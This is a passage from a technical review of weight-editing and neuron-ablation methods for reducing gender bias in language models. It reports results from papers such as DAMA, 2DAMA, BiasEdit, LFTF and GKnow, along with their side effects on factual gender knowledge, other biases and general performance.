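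With LSDM, no model lost more than half a point on any of seven tests of language, reasoning and common sense. Ordinary training did much more damage to GPT-J, whose accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 69.1% to 42.9%. The same training lowered Llama-7B's LAMBADA score by only one point.

The combined probability of "he" and "she" also stayed close to its original value in most cases, so the smaller gap doesn't generally come from suppressing pronouns. For Llama-7B on the Professions prompts, however, the combined probability fell from 32% to 23%. A proportional drop in the probability of both pronouns would have reduced the gap by 27%, but the measured reduction was 76%.

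The Professions result is probably too favourable because the edit used the same 299 professions. On ten other professions, the gap shrank by about a third. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that LSDM works poorly for professions unlike those in the edit. They didn't test whether the edited models still connect words like "sister" with "she".

#### DAMA

*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) removes gender directions from the output of feed-forward networks. Its method, DAMA, takes its keys from the last word of prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because". For each prompt, an optimiser finds three values, one each to make the model output "he", "she" and "they". Partial least squares, a statistical method, then finds the directions in which the layer's outputs vary most closely with these values.

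If C is the space of those directions, U holds the keys and V the values, DAMA looks for weights W′ that solve

minimise ‖W′U − V‖², with W′u at right angles to C for every key u

The condition stops the layer from writing anything along the gender directions. Any part of V that lies in C is therefore out of reach, and the best W′ fits the rest:

W′ = (I − P_C)VUᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹

Here I leaves a vector unchanged and P_C picks out the part of it in C. The expression after the brackets is the ordinary least-squares fit of V to U. Limisiewicz and colleagues assume that training has already made W equal to this fit, which simplifies the edit to

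W′ = (I − P_C)W

The edited layer writes nothing along C, but this edit may not be the least harmful way to achieve that, because training fitted W to predict all kinds of text, not to produce these particular values. The edit also sets the layer's contribution along C to zero at every token, rather than to a midpoint.

The next table shows results for four sizes of LLaMA. Limisiewicz and colleagues subtracted the probability of "she" from that of "he" after each profession, then estimated how strongly this difference depends on people's ratings of the profession's stereotypical and factual gender. An effect of zero means the rating has no influence on the difference.

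| Model | Layers edited | Effect of stereotype | Effect of factual gender | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 21–29 of 32 | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 26.1 → 28.9 |
| LLaMA 13B | 26–36 of 40 | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 19.8 → 21.0 |
| LLaMA 30B | 39–55 of 60 | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 20.5 → 19.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 52–71 of 80 | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 19.5 → 20.1 |

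In the 7B model, DAMA removed the measured effect of stereotypes for professions not used in the edit, but it also removed 88% of the effect of factual gender. After "The boy stayed up because", the probability of "he" fell from 54% to 9%.

Part of the apparent debiasing comes from making pronouns less likely. After "The nurse laughed because", the probability of "she" fell from 39% to 5%, while that of "he" rose only from 4% to 5%. The two became about equally likely, but their combined probability fell from 43% to about 10%. A measure based on the difference between two probabilities shrinks whenever both become small.

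The benefit is much smaller on StereoSet. The stereotype score fell from 71.9 to 69.3 in the 7B model, and by 2.4 to 2.8 points in the others. General performance was mostly preserved. The three smaller models lost at most 2.2 points on question-answering tests, but the 65B model lost 6.2 points on easy science questions, a substantial loss.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also trained a small number of additional weights in the 7B model to predict a random pronoun. This lowered the StereoSet score further, to 62.9, but nearly doubled perplexity to 51.1. DAMA was clearly less damaging, though shorter training might have narrowed the difference.

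How well DAMA transfers to other models is uncertain. When *LFTF* (Qin, Ding et al., 2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, the average gap between "he" and "she" rose from 0.33 to 0.45. The model also followed explicit gender hints such as "his" and "her" more strongly. Both changes would occur if the edit made pronouns more likely in general, so the larger gap may not reflect stronger stereotypes. The settings may also have been poorly suited to Qwen.

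#### Why the two methods edit different layers

Both LSDM, which changes early layers, and DAMA, which changes fairly late ones, reduced bias. LSDM worked less well when Cai and colleagues applied it to later layers of GPT-J. On WinoGender, the gap was 12.3 percentage points before editing, 5.2 after editing the early layers, 13.6 after editing the middle layers and 21.0 after editing the top layers. Editing the middle layers reduced the gap on WinoBias and the Professions prompts, but by less than editing the early layers did. Editing the top layers increased the gap on WinoBias and barely changed it on the Professions prompts. Cai and colleagues take these results as confirmation that early feed-forward networks are a major source of the bias.

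A simpler explanation is that the right layer to edit depends on which word the edit targets. LSDM calculates its correction for the profession word. By the top layers, attention heads have already copied gender information from that word to the end of the prompt, so a correction there comes too late. DAMA calculates its edit from the last word of the prompt, where late layers can still affect the prediction. Limisiewicz and colleagues traced strong effects to both places, but chose the later layers for DAMA because these appeared to carry less factual gender information.

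### Trying to keep factual gender

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) revised DAMA to protect factual gender. The new version, 2DAMA, uses 219 professions to find stereotypical gender and 13 word pairs such as "king" and "queen" to find factual gender. It replaces partial least squares with LEACE, so nobody has to choose in advance how many directions to remove.

2DAMA then compares how strongly each direction varies with stereotypical gender and with factual gender. It keeps a direction if the link with stereotypes is weak relative to the link with factual gender, and removes it otherwise. A threshold t sets how weak the link with stereotypes must be, and a higher t keeps more directions. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that removing stereotypical gender would leave the correlation with factual gender intact if the two occupied directions at right angles to each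 other and were independent given the activation. They concede that real models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

In Llama 2 13B, factual gender was concentrated in a few directions, while stereotypical gender was spread over many. 2DAMA kept 12 to 22 directions in each edited layer. In layer 26, for example, it kept 12 and removed 712. Across the edited layers, it removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypical gender, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

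The next table shows what percentage of each effect on pronouns in the original model remained after editing. "DAMA with LEACE" is the version without protection for factual gender.

| Model | DAMA with LEACE: stereotype | DAMA with LEACE: factual | 2DAMA: stereotype | 2DAMA: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 49% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 47% | 53% | 63% |

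2DAMA kept more factual gender information than the unprotected version in every model, but it also left more of the stereotype. In Llama 3, it preserved an extra 16 points of the factual effect and an extra 21 points of the stereotypical one. A weaker edit without protection might have done as well. The evidence of selectivity is better in the 13B model, where 2DAMA preserved an extra 15 points of the factual effect and an extra 9 points of the stereotypical one. On WinoBias, 2DAMA reduced stereotyping by about as much as the unprotected version in all three models.

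The effect on general performance was moderate. Perplexity rose from 21.3 to 23.7 in the 7B model and hardly changed in the 13B model. Accuracy on two sets of science questions fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points, with the largest loss in Llama 3. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that they may have edited too many of Llama 3's layers.

Protection for factual gender mattered more in translation. In ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, the unprotected edit reduced stereotyping in Czech but widened the accuracy gap between masculine and feminine forms from 2.1 to 17.7 points. 2DAMA narrowed the gap to 14.6 points at its usual threshold and to 7.2 at a more protective one. Translation into Czech also got somewhat worse, with scores for overlap with human translations falling from 53.8 to about 50.

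### Training a network to make the edit

A further approach trains a second network to calculate the weight changes. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, use small editor networks that receive the gradient of a bias loss and turn it into a change to feed-forward weights. The training loss is

loss = bias loss + λ × retention loss

The bias loss is zero when the model treats the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions of a StereoSet sentence alike. The retention loss, weighted by λ, penalises changes to the model's predictions on the version with an unrelated word, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys".

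The table gives BiasEdit's results on StereoSet's gender items. The edits changed between one and three of the last blocks (layers) of each model.

| Model | Stereotype score (SS) | Language-modelling score (LMS) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 → 49.4 | 93.4 → 84.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 → 48.6 | 94.6 → 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 46.2 | 93.6 → 84.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 49.2 | 95.8 → 82.4 |

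These stereotype scores are much closer to 50 than DAMA's, but a 13-point drop in LMS doesn't fit Xu and colleagues' description of "little to no impact" on language ability. BiasEdit does more than damage the model, though. If the Llama edit had only made the model choose at random often enough to lower LMS from 95.8 to 82.4, its stereotype score would have fallen to about 66, but it fell to 49.

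The comparison with run-time methods on Llama 3 is also mixed. BiasEdit removed far more measured bias than SentenceDebias, INLP or Self-Debias, but it lowered LMS more than the first two did. SentenceDebias lowered LMS by only 0.2 points but left the stereotype score at 68.6, and INLP had nearly the same result. Self-Debias lowered LMS by 40 points and still left the stereotype score at 65.5.

Without the retention loss, LMS fell by 52 points in GPT-2 medium and by 29 in Gemma. Editing the first few blocks also did more harm than editing the last few, especially in Mistral and Llama. On three question-answering tests, the edited Llama lost up to 4.8 points, while no other model lost more than 1.4. These figures are averages over edits for gender, race and religion.

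BiasEdit's editor networks calculated each edit from a batch of test sentences. The scores may therefore measure how well BiasEdit corrects the sentences it receives, rather than how one edited model would treat new ones. When Xu and colleagues replaced the answer words with synonyms, Mistral's gender score moved from 48.2 before editing to 58.2 after, further from the ideal of 50.

Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, learn a weight change from pairs of gradients. In a sentence such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", one gradient would make "she" more likely and the other "he". A small network compresses the gradient for the correct pronoun into a single number h between −1 and 1, and then reconstructs the difference between the two gradients from it. The edit is

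W′ = W + α × (weight change reconstructed from h)

where α sets its strength. Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of h and α, looking for models with less bias and nearly unchanged language ability. They report that the method can reduce bias while maintaining other capabilities, and that it worked best for gender together with INLP. Its training sentences pose a particular risk to factual gender, because they use names to determine the correct pronoun. An edit that weakens the link between "Alice" and "she" may remove information that the model needs.

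#### Choosing the right target

Standard methods for editing facts replace one answer with another, so they can easily reverse a stereotype instead of balancing it. Qin and colleagues applied four of these methods, including ROME, to Llama-3.2-3B. In one example, the original model gave "she" a probability of 53% and "he" 2% after "The nurse smiled because". After editing, the probability of "he" was 100%.

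Qin and colleagues' own method, LFTF, retrains a single block with a loss intended to balance the two pronouns. It chooses the block that most changes the direction of the hidden state on sentences about professions. This measure doesn't isolate gender, since a block can change the hidden state for many other reasons. LFTF selected the last block in both models for which Qin and colleagues describe the ranking.

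In Qwen2.5-7B, LFTF reduced the average gap between "he" and "she" from 0.33 to 0.10. The model's MMLU score fell by only one point and its coding scores rose slightly, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 50.2% to 36.9%, and on a harder version from 31.8% to 21.4%. Qin and colleagues call this a slight decline, although the model lost about a quarter of its correct answers on the first maths test and a third on the second.

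Retraining the whole model almost eliminated the gap and slightly raised its MMLU score, but the model stopped using gender hints such as "his" and "her" to choose a pronoun. Prompting the original model to give unbiased answers halved the gap and slightly improved its use of these hints.

LFTF also changed how often the model uses pronouns at all. Before retraining, Llama 3 8B assigned a probability of 5% to "he" and 50% to "she" after a prompt about a nurse. After retraining, it assigned about 50% to each, which left almost no probability for any other word. DAMA also balanced the pronouns after "nurse", but by making both unlikely. LSDM avoids both outcomes because its target preserves the pronouns' combined probability.

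## Loss of correct gender knowledge

An edit that makes "she" less likely after "nurse" usually makes it less likely after "sister" too. This is the best-documented side effect of debiasing, and it matters because people often need a model to use gender correctly. A chatbot should keep using a user's preferred pronouns once the user has given them. A model also needs gender information to answer "Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize?", an example from Limisiewicz and colleagues.

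### Early attempts to separate the two kinds of gender

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, tried to remove stereotypes from three fill-in-the-blank models (two sizes of BERT and a similar model, ELECTRA) without losing factual gender information. They measured how much a noun changes the log-odds of "he" against "she", compared with the same sentence with the noun left blank.

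Averaged over the three models, "nurse" moved the log-odds by 1.84 towards "she", more than "witch" (1.42) or "nun" (1.35). "Carpenter" moved them by 0.87 towards "he", more than "waiter" (0.71). A stereotype can shift the log-odds as much as a word's meaning does, so the size of the shift isn't enough to separate the two when editing a model.

Limisiewicz and Mareček separated gender bias from factual gender information by its source. In "___ examined the farmer for injuries because ___ was caring", putting "the nurse" in the first blank introduces stereotypical bias, while putting "she" in the second introduces factual gender. They trained a probe, a small model that reads the language model's hidden state, to detect both kinds of information. The probe first rotates the hidden state so that each kind can occupy only a few entries. Bias occupied 18 to 80 entries, depending on the model,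 and some of those entries also carried factual gender.

They then compared a filter that removes every entry carrying bias with one that spares the entries more important for factual gender. The table shows how much of the stereotype and factual gender effects on pronouns remained after filtering the last layer, measured by the average squared change in log-odds. The stereotype figures cover 104 gender-neutral nouns, mostly professions, and the factual figures cover 26 nouns such as "policewoman" and "king".

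| Model | Full filter: stereotype | Full filter: factual | Sparing filter: stereotype | Sparing filter: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 27% | 47% | 37% | 61% |
| BERT large | 52% | 51% | 58% | 85% |
| ELECTRA | 34% | 7% | 51% | 66% |

The sparing filter kept more factual gender information than the full filter in every model, but it also kept more of the stereotype. 2DAMA later showed the same trade-off. The sparing filter did better on both measures when Limisiewicz and Mareček filtered the last four layers of BERT large. It left 10% of the stereotypical effect and 21% of the factual one, while the full filter left 33% and 4%.

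They also tested whether the models could fill in a missing pronoun for a person whose name usually makes the gender clear. With the full filter on its last layer, ELECTRA's accuracy on feminine pronouns fell from 62.4% to 28.0%, while its accuracy on masculine ones rose from 68.0% to 73.1%. Without the gender information, the model mostly defaulted to "he", much as the translation models did when Manna and colleagues zeroed their attention heads. With the sparing filter, ELECTRA was more accurate than the unedited model on both kinds of pronoun. BERT base's accuracy on feminine pronouns, however, fell from 71.2% to 58.4% even with the sparing filter.

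#### DiFair

A year later, Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*, published a benchmark that scores both kinds of gender together. It has 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with one gendered word hidden. In 984 of them another word settles the gender, and in the other 1,522 nothing does. The scores are

gender-specific score = average of |p(masculine) − p(feminine)| where the gender is settled

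gender-neutral score = 1 − average of |p(masculine) − p(feminine)| where it isn't

Here p is the probability of the most likely masculine or feminine word. The gender invariance score is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so a model needs to do well on both to score high. A human annotator scored 94 out of 100, and the best model scored about 70.

Zakizadeh and colleagues applied five debiasing methods to BERT base:

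| Version of BERT base | Gender-specific | Gender-neutral | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| Further training on text with gendered words swapped | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| Small added modules trained on such text | 34.3 | 80.2 | 48.1 |
| Training to equalise predictions on automatically found prompts | 13.9 | 91.8 | 24.2 |
| Further training with more activations randomly switched off | 55.2 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
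| Orthogonal projection | 59.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 |

The three methods that increased neutrality the most also did the most damage to knowledge of factual gender. Of the 15 combinations of model and method tested across five models, only three raised the combined score, by at most 1.6 points. All three used random switching-off, and one of them made its model, ALBERT, less neutral.

Of these methods, orthogonal projection is the most similar to neutralising a gender direction. It had little effect on BERT base or DistilBERT. It raised RoBERTa's gender-neutral score by 6.9 points and lowered its gender-specific score by 4.5.

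The gender-specific score is flawed because it uses an absolute difference. A model that predicted "he" for a sister would score as well as one that predicted "she" just as confidently. The score therefore measures confidence, and any edit that makes all gendered words less likely will lower it while raising the gender-neutral score. Zakizadeh and colleagues checked for this by counting how often a model's top ten guesses included a gendered word of either kind. The figure was 98% for the original BERT base and between 93% and 98% for the debiased versions, so the debiased versions could still produce gendered words but were less sure which gender to choose.

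### The prompts in GKnow

DiFair was designed for fill-in-the-blank models, while most current models write from left to right. GKnow, the benchmark that Veloso and Schütze published in May 2026, was designed for the latter. Each prompt combines a subject with an expected answer. Both come from the same five categories:

- pronouns, such as "she";
- explicit gender words, such as "woman" or "female";
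- first names, such as "Mary";
- factually gendered nouns, such as "sister";
- stereotypically gendered words, such as "nurse" or "nurturing".

The subject and the answer come from different categories, which gives 20 types of prompt. For example, the expected answer to "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:" is "Female". A prompt is stereotypical if its subject or answer depends on a stereotype, and factual otherwise.

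The full benchmark has 91,490 prompts, of which Veloso and Schütze used 6,992. Their main experiments focus on prompts that call for a pronoun or a gender word, because the expected answers to the others have very low probabilities. For example, "mother" is only one of many words that could follow "She is a".

### Shared circuits and neurons

Veloso and Schütze looked for the smallest circuit that recovers at least 80% of a model's performance on each type of prompt. Their method, EAP-IG, combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. For each connection, it multiplies the change in activation between the original prompt and an altered one by the average slope of the loss at five points between the two.

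They then ran the circuit for one type of prompt on another type. The next table compares each factual task's own circuit with the circuit they found using stereotypical subjects and the same kind of answer.

| Factual task | Llama: own circuit | Llama: stereotype circuit | Olmo: own circuit | Olmo: stereotype circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sister" → "she" | 88% | 87% | 94% | 98% |
| "sister" → "female" | 81% | 83% | 86% | 84% |
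| "she" → "female" | 91% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

On the factual gender tasks, the stereotype circuits work about as well as the circuits found for those tasks. In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender words from stereotypes fully recovered performance on predicting them from pronouns. Llama's circuits for factual nouns recovered less of its performance on stereotypes, with 75% on predicting "she" from "nurse" and 71% on predicting "female" from "nurse".

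This is evidence that stereotypical and factual gender share some of the same connections in the model, but the experiment probably overstates how many. Veloso and Schütze built the altered prompts by replacing feminine subjects with "male" and masculine ones with "woman", for both stereotypical and factual nouns. The search for a stereotype circuit therefore measured the effect of adding factual gender to the prompt, so connections that carry factual gender would tend to score highly. A circuit for an unrelated task would also be a useful control, since some of the shared connections may just help the model process the sentence.

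The stereotype circuits also contain many connections that the factual ones lack, even though both kinds of circuit can do the same job. In Llama, 46% of the connections in either the "nurse" → "she" circuit or the "sister" → "she" circuit were in both. For gender words the figure was 42%, and Olmo's figures were slightly lower.

The evidence from neurons doesn't have the problem with altered prompts. Veloso and Schütze scored feed-forward neurons with integrated gradients and compared the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each type of prompt.

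| Prompts compared | Llama | Olmo |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" → "she" and "sister" → "she" | 70 shared | 84 shared |
| "nurse" → "female" and "sister" → "female" | 57 shared | 76 shared |
| "nurse" → "she" and "nurse" → "female" | 9 shared | 22 shared |

Which neurons rank highly depends much more on the word the model has to produce than on whether a stereotype or a fact calls for that word. For example, one neuron in layer 29 of Olmo promotes "she" and "her" and suppresses "he" and "his", and it ranks highly for both stereotypical and factual subjects. Zeroing a neuron like this weakens the step that turns gender information into a pronoun, whether the information is stereotypical or factual. Stereotypical and factual gender could still be more separate in earlier layers, before the model selects a word.

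### Zeroing the neurons

For the main editing experiment, Veloso and Schütze selected the neurons that ranked highest for predicting gender words from stereotypical subjects, as someone trying to reduce bias might. They then set each one to zero or to its average value. The table shows the results for 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Measure | Unedited | Zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answer, stereotypical prompts | 67.7% | 47.0% | 61.5% |
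| Expected answer, factual prompts | 91.5% | 79.9% | 88.2% |
| Male–female gap, stereotypical prompts | 21.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| Male–female gap, factual prompts | 43.8 | 18.0 | 39.8 |
| Stereotypical answer, StereoSet | 65.3% | 62.6% | 65.5% |

For the GKnow prompts, the percentages are again shares of the combined probability given to the expected answer, the opposite gender and a neutral word. The gaps are in percentage points and were apparently calculated from the original probabilities, not these shares.

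Zeroing reduced the gap by 66% on stereotypical prompts and by 59% on factual ones, so it weakened correct gender knowledge almost as much as bias. The unedited model preferred the correct answer on every factual prompt. After zeroing, it did so on 89.6%, and the errors were split almost evenly between the opposite gender and the neutral word. Zeroing 50 random neurons changed the expected answer's share by no more than 0.02 points on either kind of prompt, so the loss depended on which neurons were zeroed.

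The balance between the two genders gives a less flattering picture of the benefit. Dividing the average share of the expected answer by that of the opposite gender gives the following odds:

| Edit | Llama: stereotypical | Llama: factual | Olmo: stereotypical | Olmo: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 12.8 | 2.4 | 11.3 |
| 10 neurons set to zero | 2.4 | 11.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| 50 neurons set to zero | 2.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
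| 50 neurons set to average | 2.0 | 9.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Zeroing 50 neurons in Llama halved the odds of the correct gender but lowered the odds of the stereotypical one by only 16%. Odds exaggerate this difference, because the same proportional loss in log odds reduces high odds by a larger percentage than low ones. The log odds of the expected gender fell by 20% on stereotypical prompts and 27% on factual ones. The expected answer's share of probability on stereotypical prompts fell further, because zeroing also shifted probability to neutral words.

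In Llama, holding the same 50 neurons at their averages changed the stereotypical odds as much as zeroing them did, with much less harm to the factual odds. But in Olmo, using the averages did far more damage than zeroing them. The correct answer's share on factual prompts fell from 90.1% to 57.5%, and the gap fell from about 40 points to 4.5. The share of StereoSet's unrelated words also rose from 7.8% to 20.5%, so the damage wasn't limited to gender. It's not clear why the models differ so much, but the averages may be far from these neurons' usual values at the words where they matter in Olmo.

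### Why a stereotype benchmark misses the loss

On StereoSet, the zeroed Llama shows a small, statistically insignificant drop in stereotypical answers and a rise of only 1.3 points in unrelated ones. StereoSet doesn't test whether the model still connects "sister" with "she", so using it alone would miss any loss of that knowledge.

The stereotypical half of GKnow would be even more misleading on its own, because the expected answer became much less likely there, which counts as success. On the factual half, the same change counts as damage. Setting Olmo's components to their averages lowered the stereotypical answer's share on StereoSet from 65.6% to 48.0%, which looks like excellent debiasing if one ignores the results for unrelated words.

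DiFair does detect the loss of correct gender knowledge. Veloso and Schütze used its sentences that end with the hidden word, 63 neutral and 49 gender-specific. Zeroing 50 neurons in Llama reduced the gap between masculine and feminine words from 6.5 to 2.2 points on the neutral sentences, and from 45.6 to 15.3 on the gender-specific ones. Putting these figures into DiFair's formula gives a gender invariance score of about 61 before the edit and 26 after it. In Olmo, the score falls from about 63 to 42.

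### Is zeroing neurons unreliable in general?

Veloso and Schütze conclude in their abstract that ablation (setting components to zero or to their average value) is an unreliable way to remove bias. Elsewhere they caution more narrowly against "unfiltered neuron ablation as the sole method". The evidence better supports this narrower claim.

Veloso and Schütze's results depend heavily on how they selected neurons. Their score measures how much a neuron raises the probability of the expected answer, so it tends to select neurons that help produce gendered words of any kind. Liu and colleagues instead scored neurons by their effect on the gap between two groups, and found that zeroing neurons important for either group ruined their models. Some of the neurons that Veloso and Schütze zeroed in Llama may have been of this more general type, since zeroing them made neutral words much more likely.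 Selecting neurons by the gap would probably avoid some of this shift towards neutral words, but it might not protect factual gender, because a neuron that raises the probability of "she" relative to "he" after "nurse" could easily do the same after "sister".

The effect of the number of neurons zeroed also depends on the model. Zeroing ten neurons in Llama did little harm to factual gender, but it didn't bring the two genders closer to balance on stereotypical prompts. In Olmo, zeroing ten neurons gave most of the benefit of zeroing 50, with a smaller loss of factual gender. A developer would need to test several numbers on each model rather than reuse a published one.

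It's less clear whether the result depends on model size. Both models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that larger models and other architectures need testing. Larger models generally had higher gender-specific scores in DiFair, but that doesn't show that their factual knowledge would survive an edit.

The test is also fairly small. The reported percentages are consistent with 80 stereotypical and 182 factual prompts, apparently some calling for pronouns and others for gender words. The neurons were found using only gender-word prompts, and in Llama they overlap little with those found using pronoun prompts. Averaging over both kinds of prompt may therefore hide a larger loss on words like "female" and a smaller one on pronouns.

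### Selecting only neurons specific to stereotypes

Veloso and Schütze tried to preserve correct gender knowledge in Llama by leaving the shared neurons alone and editing only those that contribute to stereotypes. They zeroed neurons that appeared only in the set for predicting gender words from stereotypes. The edit was harmless but didn't reduce bias. With 50 such neurons at zero, the expected answer's share rose from 67.7% to 68.0% on stereotypical prompts and from 91.5% to 91.8% on factual ones, and the model's preferred answer didn't change on any prompt.

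This is some evidence that Llama has no separate group of stereotype neurons, at least among its feed-forward neurons. But the way the neurons were chosen made a weak result likely. Of the top 100 neurons for these prompts, 57 were also in the top 100 for factual nouns, leaving at most 43 exclusive to stereotypes. Some of the 50 zeroed neurons therefore probably ranked below the top 100 and contributed little to begin with. The selection also excluded every shared neuron, including any that matter a lot for stereotypes but only slightly for factual gender.

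A graded score could keep such neurons:

score = contribution on stereotypical prompts − λ × contribution on factual prompts

where λ sets how much weight to give to factual gender. Another option is to adapt the check that Yu and Ananiadou used for arithmetic, by zeroing candidates one at a time and rejecting any that make "she" less likely after "sister". Either approach would need factual prompts for selection and different ones for testing.

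Neither is certain to work, because the same neurons may carry both kinds of gender information in similar proportions. 2DAMA selected directions instead of neurons in a comparable way and still lost much of the factual effect. The loss may be acceptable for some purposes. Karvonen and Marks, for example, wanted only to stop gender from influencing hiring decisions, and a model that screens résumés rarely has to choose between "he" and "she".

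## Effects on other biases, other prompts and later training

An edit that passes a gender benchmark and preserves the link between "sister" and "she" may still worsen racial or age bias, or fail on prompts in another format. Its effect may also wear off when someone trains the model further.

### Other kinds of bias

#### An image model

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) edited CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They studied the part that processes images, a transformer with 384 attention heads, so their results may not hold for language models. The model classified the people in 25,416 photographs by occupation and labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

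Yasser and colleagues measured gender bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the model's answers within an occupation are unrelated to gender and 1 if the relationship is as strong as possible. Holding four heads at their average outputs lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average.

The four heads came from a search of 2,400 combinations of thresholds on the same photographs, which kept the combination with the lowest V that didn't reduce accuracy. This selection is unlikely to explain the fall in V, which was almost ten times the standard deviation across random sets. The accuracy gain is less convincing because it was only about two standard deviations above the random average.

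The edit also moved errors from one occupation to another. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points for doctors but fell by 5.4 for nurses, because the model labelled more nurses as doctors. Yasser and colleagues consider the edit a way to diagnose bias and don't recommend using it to remove it.

One head accounted for 87% of the reduction in V for doctors. Holding only that head at its average raised age bias for guards from V = 0.238 to 0.252. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, since the photographs include only 29 older guards, of whom the model recognised 12 instead of 13. But the head also ranked highly in the search for age bias, so a side effect is plausible.

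#### Language models

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) ran a much broader test on ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They applied four debiasing methods to each model, targeting gender, race, religion and profession in turn, for a total of 160 experiments. Two of the methods set activations to zero along a bias direction, one in the next-to-last layer and the other in the last five layers. The other two were BiasEdit and a prompt asking for unbiased answers. In each experiment, they measured all four kinds of bias on StereoSet.

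ICAT, StereoSet's combined score, improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of experiments and worsened significantly in 31.5% of tests on untargeted biases. When the target was race, for example, ICAT fell by an average of 1.7 points on race items and 3.2 points on profession items.

However, ICAT also falls when a model becomes less coherent, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more bias. The average language-modelling score fell in seven of the ten models. Chand and colleagues also plotted stereotype scores separately and found many edits that reduced the targeted bias but increased another. Religion had some of the largest changes in both directions, but its score is based on only 78 items and has a margin of error of about 11 points.

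The two methods that zero a direction also barely worked on their own targets. They lowered the targeted stereotype score in 35% of experiments when applied to one layer and in 42.5% when applied to five. An edit with random effects would lower it about half the time. One possible reason is that Chand and colleagues calculated each direction from the final layer but used it in earlier layers, where the concept may lie along a different direction. The study is therefore stronger evidence that poorly fitted edits damage models than that a successful gender edit worsens racial bias.

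Retraining provides a clearer example. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three chat models to prefer the correct answers to BBQ's gender questions, then tested them on other kinds of bias. In the table, "unclear" questions don't give enough information, so the model should answer that it can't tell.

| Model | Gender, unclear | Physical appearance, unclear | Physical appearance, clear |
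|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.6% → 99.4% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% → 89.4% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.4% → 100% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

The models became better at questions about appearance when they had enough information, but more likely to guess when they didn't. Overall accuracy on appearance rose in every model, so averaging the two kinds of question hides this loss. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the guesses followed stereotypes. When questions about other biases lacked enough information, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 11.6 points on race, but Llama's accuracy fell by 5.6 points on sexual orientation and 4.0 on disability.

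#### Overlapping directions

Edits to a gender direction can affect race if the two directions overlap. Let u be the gender direction, w the race direction and b the gender midpoint. Moving an activation v to the midpoint changes its position along w by

−(v·u − b)(u·w)

If the gender direction u and the race direction w are at right angles, u·w is zero and the gender edit doesn't change an activation's position along w. If u·w is 0.3, an activation that starts 2 above the gender midpoint moves by −0.6 along w, which could increase or reduce racial bias. Karvonen and Marks edited gender and race together, so their low bias scores don't show how a gender edit alone would affect racial bias.

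### New prompts

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tests whether an edit made for one kind of prompt works on another. Nguyen and Tan studied race, but the same problem could easily affect gender. They gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B short profiles of university or job applicants in which only the name suggested a race.

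Their bias score compares decisions about applicants with the same qualifications but Asian, Black, Latino or White names. It is 100 times the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions, averaged over many profiles. A model that always treats the four alike scores 0, and one that always accepts two and rejects two scores 50, the maximum.

#### Averaging a subspace

Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search to look for a subspace, a set of directions, that encoded race in one layer at the last token of the prompt. The method replaces the part of an activation inside a candidate subspace with the corresponding part from another applicant's profile. It searches for the subspace where this swap changes the decision as if only the name had changed. The best subspace for Gemma had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the hidden state.

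To reduce bias, they replaced the part of each activation that lies in the subspace with its average over applicants of all races. The table shows the results for Gemma, with the change in the overall acceptance rate in percentage points.

| Prompts used to find the subspace | Prompts used for testing | Bias score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Admissions | 13.5 → 5.8 | +5.0 |
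| Hiring | Hiring | 8.6 → 5.3 | +2.3 |
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.3 → 2.7 | +4.3 |
| Admissions, ordinary sentences | Admissions, bulleted list | 9.5 → 3.1 | −37.2 |
| Admissions, bulleted list | Admissions, ordinary sentences | 10.9 → 6.4 | +2.1 |
| Admissions, race implied | Admissions, race stated | 22.3 → 4.8 | +20.5 |

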